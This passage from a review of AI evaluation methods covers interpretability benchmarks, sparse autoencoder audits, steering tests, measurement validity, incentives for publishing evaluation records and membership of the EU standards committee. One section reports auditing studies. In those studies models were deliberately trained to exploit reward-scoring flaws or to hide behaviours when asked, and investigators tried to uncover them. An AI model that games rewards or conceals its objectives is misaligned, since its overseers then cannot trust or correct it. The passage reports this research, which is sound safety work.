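| What replaces the removed components | m(∅) | m(A alone) | Score of A | m(B alone) | Score of B |
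|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 3 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | 1 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Activations from the altered sentence | −2 | 4 | 6 / 6 = 1 | −2 | 0 / 6 = 0 |

With zeros, A accounts for three quarters of the behaviour and B for the rest. With the altered sentence, A accounts for all of it, because B does the same thing in both cases. Both results are correct, because using zeros measures everything that pushes the model towards "Mary", while using the altered sentence measures only what makes the model tell the two sentences apart. A circuit score should therefore be reported with the replacement used, just like a deletion score for an explanation.

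### A common test for circuits

Researchers used to compare methods for finding circuits mostly with their own tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with fixed tasks, altered prompts and scoring. The tasks are completing the sentence about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the leaderboards use private test sets.

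A large circuit can score well because it contains most of the model, so MIB tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It reports the performance ratio, which is the area under the curve of f against circuit size (higher is better), and the model distance, which is the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better). The two measures can give conflicting results because f can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If f were 1.3 at every size, the performance ratio would be high, at 1.3, but the model distance would be 0.3 instead of the ideal 0, because the circuits would do better at the task than the model they are supposed to explain.

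The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch each connection separately and measure the effect, but this takes too long on large models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A refined version, EAP-IG-inputs, performed best overall. On the Mary and John task, its model distance was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the hardest science questions, its distance with Llama was 0.22.

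Methods that searched for circuits using altered prompts also did better than those that used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because MIB scores circuits with altered prompts. A benchmark that used average activations instead might have ranked different methods higher.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from a competition that used MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the results of several existing methods. Another dropped connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative when the team resampled the data. Both approaches often beat the earlier methods, but there was no clear winner. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, the second team's method had a better performance ratio than EAP-IG-inputs (1.22 against 1.05)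 but a much worse model distance (0.45 against 0.14).

### Swapping one concept

MIB also tests claims about concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model adds numbers by carrying the one, and that a certain direction stores the carry. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 0 for 30 + 47. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but sets that direction to its value from 30 + 47. If the claim is right, the model should omit the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

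The tests gave little support to the claim about carrying. Even the best method made the right prediction in only 54% of cases on Llama, averaged over layers, and results on Gemma 2 were at chance. These models may not carry the one at all, or they may store the carry in a form that the methods could not find. Support for other claims was much stronger. On the multiple-choice questions, the same method located the model's chosen answer with an average accuracy of 94% on Llama.

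That method, distributed alignment search, learns its directions from examples in which the researcher has already specified what each swap should do, so it unsurprisingly beats methods without this help. A more informative comparison is between sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to break activations down into concepts, and the model's individual neurons. MIB used the same procedure to select the relevant features and neurons. When the concept was a city's continent, neurons scored 66% on Gemma 2 and sparse autoencoder features scored 64%. The features were generally no better on the other concepts either.

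In the 2025 competition, a fourth team improved on distributed alignment search by adding non-linear steps to its training, which raised accuracy on the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70% on Llama. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain. In the arithmetic example, a sufficiently flexible method could compute the carry from the digits itself, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model computes it. A high score from such a method therefore needs a further control, such as checking that the method fails on a model that cannot add.

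### Are sparse autoencoders any good?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. If **x** is the original list and **z** the longer one, then

**z** = σ(W₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = W₂**z** + **b**₂

where σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that **x̂** is close to **x** while few entries of **z** are active. Each entry is called a feature or latent, and the hope is that each one corresponds to a concept that a person would recognise.

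Training a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a model's activations doesn't guarantee that its features explain anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each time and still explain nothing. Another problem is absorption, in which a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific features respond to those instead.

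SAEBench scores autoencoders on eight measures, including reconstruction. In one test, a language model describes a feature in words and then predicts which passages will activate it. In another, researchers change a few features to make a model place Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language Parisians speak. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types. The Matryoshka type was slightly worse than its main rivals at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures, an advantage that testing reconstruction alone would have hidden. On several tasks, though, simpler methods did better than any autoencoder.

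SAEBench became the standard test, and in May 2026 one of its contributors published an audit of it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of SAEBench's measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, both of which involve deleting features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, deletes the features most associated with gender, and checks whether the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one profession and checks whether only the classifier for that profession gets worse.

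Chanin ran three kinds of check.

- **Repeating the test.** He scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. For the steadiest measures it was about 0.2%.
- **Following training.** With 500 deleted features, scores on both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.
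- **Using known answers.** He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and added a perfect one for comparison. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the 35 beat the perfect one.

The audit also weakens Karvonen and colleagues' finding that spurious correlation removal showed clear differences between types of autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders' lead on that measure and on targeted probe perturbation is now weak evidence that they are better, but they also led on measures that Chanin did not reject.

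The most reliable measure was a newer version of "sparse probing", which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a handful of features and uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even this measure did not reliably separate similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained three times, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. Most research on autoencoders tests small changes like these, so an improvement reported from one run on a noisy measure may be due to chance.

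A good probing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept parts of autoencoders frozen at random values throughout training. On sparse probing with five features, these autoencoders scored only 3–8% lower than fully trained ones.

### When a prompt works better

If a direction in a model's activations represents a concept, adding it to the activations should make the model write about that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this "steering" on two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts at each of four places in the models. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1)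 = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives an overall score of zero. A method therefore cannot score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly and ignore the instruction.

AxBench also tests how well a method detects whether a text contains the concept. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model about the concept, or tells it to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
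| LoRA | Retrains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | Uses the feature that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
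| Word counts | Ignores the model entirely | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means, the simple subtraction that Fuentes and Mueller used for their "expert" direction, beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. It needs labelled examples, which the autoencoders' training did not. Using the same examples to choose an autoencoder feature nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering.

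A classifier that used only word counts, and no data from inside the model, scored 0.914 on AxBench's detection test, so most of the concepts were recognisable from vocabulary alone. High scores on this test are therefore poor evidence about a model's internal workings. The steering scores are better evidence because they depend on changing the model.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebutted AxBench's conclusion. AxBench had relied on labels that a language model wrote for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. On several forums, the features they chose steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

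The improvement is real but hard to compare with the original result. The later paper kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, whereas AxBench sampled from all the labelled features, so it showed that some features steer well but not that a typical one does. Its concepts also seem to have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. The paper also reports cases where AxBench's judge gave no credit to texts that were plainly about the right topic, which could affect the scores of every method in the table.

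### Planting the answer in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts or circuits in an ordinary language model. Chanin's artificial activations avoid this problem, as do the hand-built networks for testing feature attribution. MIB includes a model trained to solve the Mary and John task with a known circuit, which allows a direct check of whether a method picks out the right connections.

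| How the circuit was found | Planted circuit: right connections identified (higher is better) | GPT-2: model distance (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5: model distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
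| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Methods' results on the planted circuit did not predict their results on GPT-2 well. Exact patching did worse than chance on the planted circuit but had the lowest distance of any method on GPT-2. Attribution patching with average activations did well on the planted circuit but much worse than competing methods on GPT-2. This may be partly because the columns use different scores, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing exactly the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow.

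Results can fail to carry over even from one artificial model to another. When Chanin made reasonable changes to his artificial model, the correlation between an autoencoder's score on spurious correlation removal and its true quality fell from +0.90 to −0.10. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that a real model's activations are sums of separate directions, and Chanin's artificial activations are built that way. If real models store some concepts differently, an autoencoder could do well on the artificial data and still miss those concepts in a real model.

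Other researchers plant a behaviour and ask investigators to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model they trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is good evidence for giving auditors deeper access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, since the successful teams could also read the training data.

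*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent, which evaluating the tools alone would not have shown. The agent did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs.

Investigators in these games know there is something to find, and the organisers can tell them whether they found it. With an ordinary model, a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether the model has no problem or the method missed it. A behaviour that researchers trained in deliberately over a short period may also leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually. The games are still useful for estimating how often a method misses a known problem, especially if researchers plant the problems in different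 ways.

### Standardising through shared tools

Much of the practical standardisation in this field has come from software. TransformerLens and NNsight are code libraries that let researchers read and change a model's activations without writing new code for each experiment. The website Neuronpedia lets people look up the features of published autoencoders and their labels, and hosts the results of SAEBench. Groups that use the same tools can at least be sure they are discussing the same feature.

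Studies that share tools also share those tools' weaknesses. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe single words and miss broader ideas. They accept that this partly explains the autoencoders' poor results, and Jørgensen and Hansen's better results with different labels suggest the same. Much of the evidence in this section also comes from Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from 2024, because Google published a large set of ready-made autoencoders for it, so conclusions about sparse autoencoders in general are often based on that set.

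### Should every method meet the same standard?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and with different kinds of input. It should also be predictive, meaning that it can be used to predict how the model will behave in new situations.

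The paper's main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a neuron causes the masculine form, and every doctor in the test data is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is stereotyping, or to men, which would mean it is using the correct gender. The test data fit both explanations, but a sentence in which the doctor is a woman can distinguish them because each predicts a different result.

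| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks (models built to decide through concepts that experts define) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps (pictures of which words a model draws on) | No | No | No |
| Probing (training a classifier to read a concept from activations) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four methods meets all three criteria. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and do not cover circuits. Paulo and Belrose provide independent support for the "no" on reproducibility. They found that only about 30% of features reappear when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

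The criteria are most useful for individual claims. The claim about carrying the one was falsifiable, and it mostly failed, even though it came from the best method in the benchmark. But the criteria don't include thresholds. If a claim about the hiring model correctly predicts 80 out of 100 decisions on new résumés, someone still has to decide whether that is enough. That score would mean little if a simple count of words such as "career break" correctly predicted 85.

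Barez and colleagues write that the field's standards "are still evolving" and propose an evaluation framework with five dimensions. They also distinguish six research orientations. For example, some researchers want a complete account of how a model works, while others want tools for particular safety tasks.

These different aims are a strong argument against a single ranking. Prompting ranked first for steering in AxBench, but it doesn't identify which direction in the model represents a concept. An autoencoder might find a concept nobody expected, but difference in means only finds concepts someone has thought to look for. Even among autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues think any combined score would depend on arbitrary weights, and Chanin's results support them. Rankings from different measures agreed moderately when he compared very different autoencoders, with an average correlation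 of 0.44. For similar autoencoders the correlation was only 0.08, so averaging those rankings would mean almost nothing.

Separate rankings for different purposes let anyone whose method loses say that it was built for another purpose. Whatever its purpose, though, every method should beat a random version of itself, give similar results when repeated, and be compared with the simplest alternative that does the same job. Any further tests should depend on the claim. An auditor who wants a warning of hidden behaviour could use a direction in the model's activations that nobody can interpret, provided that it gives few false alarms and catches most of the planted cases. A researcher who says that a model carries the one when adding has to show that removing the carry changes the answer from 42 to 32.

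## Why disciplines and institutions are slow to agree

Two interpretability researchers who disagree about whether a model carries the one when it adds can usually find an experiment they would both accept. People from different professions often struggle to find such a test because they use the same words for different things and trust different kinds of evidence. Even when they agree on good practice, few of them gain by following it, because a full record of a test mostly helps other people. Many of the people affected by a formal standard also cannot afford to help write it.

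### Is the hiring model biased?

Suppose 250 women and 150 men apply for nursing jobs, and recruiters consider 100 of the women and 80 of the men qualified. The hiring model picks 75 women and 60 men, all of them qualified.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 250 | 150 |
| Qualified, according to recruiters | 100 | 80 |
| Picked by the model | 75 | 60 |
| Share of all applicants picked | 30% | 40% |
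| Share of qualified applicants picked | 75% | 75% |

An American lawyer would notice that women's selection rate is only 0.75 times men's, below the usual warning threshold of 0.8, and would ask whether the employer can show that its criteria relate to the job. A machine-learning researcher might compare recall, find that it is 75% for both groups, and report no bias. A psychometrician, who measures abilities and traits with tests, would ask how the recruiters decided who was qualified. If they underrated women, the equal recall figures could hide the same bias in the model. An accountant would ask which definition of fairness the vendor had promised to meet, and whether its records support the numbers.

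None of the four has made a mistake, and a standard that only required "a test for bias" would accept any of their tests. The psychometrician's definition, called measurement invariance, has an exact form. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the score, ξ the true level of the trait, *g* the person's group and F the probability distribution of scores. Two nurses of equal ability should have the same chance of any given score, whatever their gender. The hiring model meets this condition only if the recruiters' verdicts are a good stand-in for ability, which the equation cannot show.

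Other words cause similar trouble. The following table simplifies, since people within each profession also disagree.

| | Machine-learning researcher | Psychometrician | Lawyer | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A score holds up on new data of the same kind | Evidence supports the intended meaning of a score | A rule or decision has legal force | A recorded transaction really took place |
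| Audit | A search for failures in a model | A review of whether a test is sound and fair | An inquiry into whether an organisation met its duties | An independent examination against criteria, ending in an opinion |
| Bias | Systematic error, or unequal error rates | Different scores for people of equal ability | Unlawful discrimination | Slanted estimates, or a partial auditor |
| Explanation | What in the model or input produced an output | How test takers arrive at their answers | Reasons that a person can contest | A manager's answer, which needs checking |
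| Accepted evidence | Held-out data and controlled experiments | Several kinds of evidence for one interpretation | Documents, testimony and statistics, weighed against a burden of proof | Sampled records and outside confirmation |

For some claims, the machine-learning researcher's evidence is enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when statistics alone can support a conclusion. To claim that a model would do about as well on more items of the same kind, it is sufficient that the test items are independent of the model, that they are independent random draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. Bigger claims need additional assumptions. In their notation,

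M(F) ∧ A → I

which means that measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. The hiring model agrees with the recruiters on 355 of the 400 applicants, or 89%, which is a measurement. "The model picks good nurses" is an inference, and it assumes that the applicants recruiters favour turn out to be good nurses. More statistics on the same 400 applicants could not test that assumption, but the hospital could follow up the nurses it hired.

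Psychometricians expect evidence for such assumptions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds: whether the items cover the trait, whether test takers reach their answers in the expected way, whether the answers fit together as theory predicts, whether scores correlate with other measures as they should, and what follows from using the scores. It also notes that causal inference researchers use "construct validity" more narrowly, for one type of validity among several. Borrowing the term from social science therefore does not settle its meaning.

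### Evaluation as social science

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should adopt the way social scientists measure contested ideas such as democracy. It distinguishes four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term, and the systematised concept is one explicit definition of it. The measurement instruments are the procedures that apply the definition, and the measurements are the results. The paper argues that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to a procedure, so nobody can tell exactly what the procedure measures.

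Their main example is a test for text that demeans social groups. An evaluator chooses the groups and lists linguistic patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The evaluator then writes instructions for the people who do the counting and a rule for adding up the results. If the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", disabled people are more likely than programmers to notice the gap. A programmer is more likely to find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. Keeping the definition separate from the procedure lets each of them check the part they understand.

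The choice of definition can also have legal consequences. Measuring how often a model repeats its training data requires a minimum length for a copied passage. A 40-token passage counts if the minimum is 30, but not if it is 50. In a copyright dispute, a developer and a publisher using different minimums could both run their tests correctly and report very different amounts of copying.

Some computer scientists doubt that benchmarks need all this. Moritz Hardt, whose view Sühr and colleagues discuss, values benchmarks because they produce stable rankings. When Recht and colleagues recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. Sühr and colleagues accept this but add that rankings are stable only when the models were trained on the same data. Competing companies train their language models on different data.

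Borrowing from psychology can also go too far. Suppose a personality questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse-scores half its items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 every time gets 4 on the normal items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones, so its average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across traits, so the model would look like an ordinary person on this test even though its answers had nothing to do with the questions. Wallach and colleagues also warn against giving models tests designed for people, and want to adopt the process of measurement without the questionnaires.

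Even psychometric procedures are hard to apply to language models. Psychometricians calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults, but nobody has defined the population of language models. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, so treating them as 4,500 independent test takers would greatly overstate the evidence. Kearns gives a related reason why psychologists' usual statistical tool mostly picked up model size. The tool makes no allowance for a scaling law because human abilities do not follow one.

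To the objection about cost, Wallach and colleagues reply that anyone can write down a definition without hiring a social scientist, although they recommend consulting one when the stakes are high. To the complaint that choosing a definition is subjective, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) answers that benchmark creators already choose one, and that an unstated choice is more subjective than a stated one. This is a good reply for any single benchmark, but it doesn't follow that written definitions would lead people to agree. A developer and a disability group could read the same definition and still disagree about "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues also argue from examples, and a trial comparing teams that use their framework with teams working as usual would be stronger evidence.

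Some critics of current practice claim more than the evidence supports. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which applies the same framework, cites the review of 445 benchmark papers when it calls many benchmarks "largely useless". However, that review recorded only what the papers reported.

### Who pays for full records

Even with better definitions, someone would still have to document each test. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everybody needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. Complete records of test runs have the same problem.

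Suppose there are ten research groups, and a group that publishes a full record loses 5 points while each of the other nine gains 1. If all ten publish, each gains 9 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 4. If none do, each gets 0. If *k* of the other groups publish, a group ends up with *k* − 5 points if it also publishes and *k* if it doesn't. Publishing leaves it 5 points worse off whatever the others do, so if each group considers only its own gain, nobody publishes.

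| Change | Each group's result if all publish | What a group gains or loses by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −5 |
| A converter cuts the cost to 1 | +8 | −1 |
| Authorship credit is worth 2 | +6 | −3 |
| Converter and credit together | +10 | +1 |
| A journal requires records and checks half of all papers; rejection costs a group 20 | +4 | +5 |

With a converter, a small reward is enough to make publishing worthwhile, but some reward is still needed while any cost remains. The journal's requirement works even at full cost if the journal checks more than a quarter of papers, because 20 × 0.25 = 5.

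However, a requirement may produce poor records. If a nearly empty record is enough for the journal, each of the ten groups might lose 1 by producing one and gain 0.1 from each of the other nine. Every group would then be 0.1 worse off than if nobody had published anything. The journal would have to check what the records contain as well as whether they exist.

Real groups differ more than these ten do. A university group may gain citations from a full record, while a company may lose customers if the record shows a weak result. For the company, staff time could be the smallest part of the cost.

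Batzner and colleagues already make conversion easier and give contributors credit. People who contribute substantially to a release of Every Eval Ever become co-authors of the paper about that release, and the first such paper has nearly 50 authors. The database had received over a hundred data contributions by May 2026. It is unknown how many of these were prompted by the promise of authorship.

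Conferences mostly reward improved scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Hardt's "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers must justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score. Leading conferences have not insisted on thorough reporting. They accepted the papers covered by the benchmark review, few of which used statistical tests, and the papers covered by the study of inference engines, most of which did not name the engine.

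A funder can change such habits. In 1959 Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of shared testing in a thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he sent his data to other researchers by post. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, shared testing became the norm only after DARPA, one of the main funders of AI research, adopted it in the late 1980s. DARPA did so because it wanted to know whether the projects it paid for were making progress. Much less is known about whether today's funders reward researchers for publishing full records.

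### Who writes Europe's AI standards

A legal requirement could reach companies that have no use for authorship credit, but someone has to write the standard behind it. For the EU's AI Act, JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, does this. The committee doesn't publish a list of its members, but *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identifies 143 of them, mostly through LinkedIn.

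| Members identified | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) at more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants looking for clients may be keener to mention it than civil servants are.

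In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry supplied the majority of members. It later told the European Ombudsman, who was looking into a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, that according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. Part of the difference may come from how members were categorised, since a self-employed consultant could count as "independent" in one survey and as industry in the other. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

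Head counts are a poor guide to influence. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the texts. National standards bodies hold the votes, and on the AI committee of Britain's body only two of 89 members came from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a manager. The head of a national delegation has to present the position its national committee agreed on, which limits but does not remove an employer's influence.

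Smaller organisations need money for membership fees and travel, but above all they need time. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 held its 13th plenary in November 2025, with around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. The committee dates from June 2021, so it has held about three plenaries a year, in addition to its working-group meetings. If an academic spent one day a week on this work for 45 weeks, at €400 a day, and travelled to three plenaries at €1,000 each, the time would cost €18,000 and the travel €3,000. A travel grant would therefore cover only a seventh of the total.

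The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small firms. The money is for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part, and the Commission says that it offsets most of their costs. The organisations have no vote, but the small firms' organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions' organisation, ETUC, leads the task group on inclusiveness. A university researcher or a small charity outside these four has to look for other grants. By comparison, the civil-rights groups that commented on NIST's draft guidance needed only to write a letter.

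Industry still has a good claim to many of the seats. Companies will have to apply the standards, and their engineers know which tests are feasible on a real product. The Commission calls industry's majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Its checklist for reviewing them includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Both would be hard to achieve without people who build such systems.

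Engineers are less well placed to interpret legal terms. Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, explains why JTC 21 did not standardise a provision of the Act that lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The provision is a conditional permission, not a requirement, there was little earlier work to draw on, and the committee lacked specific knowledge. He asks how anyone would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". His account supports bringing in more lawyers, but it equally supports leaving some judgements to regulators and courts. JTC 21 did approve a technical specification, based on an ISO text, on treating unwanted bias in two common types of machine learning, but *Standardised bias?* points out that this document is not a standard.

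One dispute within the committee was over the meaning of "risk", which is risk to the organisation in ISO/IEC 42001 but risk to the public in the AI Act. Under the ISO meaning, the hiring model's vendor could weigh harm to applicants against its own profits. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality-management requirement. The dispute held up work on that requirement for over a year, and the Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable for it. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the ISO definition on the international committee, where civil society is even less represented.

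### Organisations that try to bridge the gaps

The EvalEval Coalition and MLCommons try to bring these groups together without the formalities of a standards body. They are easier to join, but they cannot require anyone to use what they produce.

The EvalEval Coalition's paper on Every Eval Ever lists contributors from universities, IBM, Meta, Hugging Face, Cisco and Oxford University Press, among others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them, although developers' own records have the largest gaps. Anyone can propose a change to the format. After an open discussion, the maintainers accept, amend, postpone or reject the proposal, by majority if necessary.

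This procedure has produced a working format and database within a few months, partly because it avoids the hardest disagreements. Contributors had to agree that a record should have a field for temperature, but not on which temperature is right. The coalition's other main product, the Evaluation Cards website, involves a similar compromise. Reuel and colleagues found many recommendations about decisions that evaluators make before or during a test, such as whether to run a pilot. They left most of these out of the site's fields because published documents seldom mention such decisions, and blank forms had put people off earlier reporting schemes. As a result, the site gives readers little information about how carefully evaluators designed a test.

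MLCommons is an industry consortium that also includes academics. Besides the AILuminate safety benchmark, it maintains Croissant, the dataset format whose governance the EvalEval Coalition adapted, and MLPerf, which tests how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies that enter MLPerf review one another's results before publication, and as competitors they have a reason to look for faults. MLPerf also faces weaker obstacles than most AI evaluation, because speed is measured in agreed units and a chip maker that publishes a fast time may win customers. A safety benchmark has neither advantage, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and a company may prefer not to publish a bad result.

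von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, present the views of MLCommons' working group on science and supercomputing, whose contributors come from universities, American and British national laboratories, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Dell. They name four barriers to wider use of benchmarks: the resources that tests consume, limited access to specialised hardware, a shortage of people who know how to design a benchmark, and uncertainty about what the results mean for a user's own application. They also warn that hardware vendors may optimise for the benchmarks and neglect newer problems.

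They propose "benchmark carpentry", training modelled on Software Carpentry, which has taught programming to scientists since 1998. It could make good practice easier for small groups, as a converter does. The skills they describe, such as monitoring a system, finding bottlenecks and designing repeatable tests, are mainly those of a computer engineer. These skills would help the hospital's staff run the hiring test properly, but not judge whether the recruiters had underrated the women.
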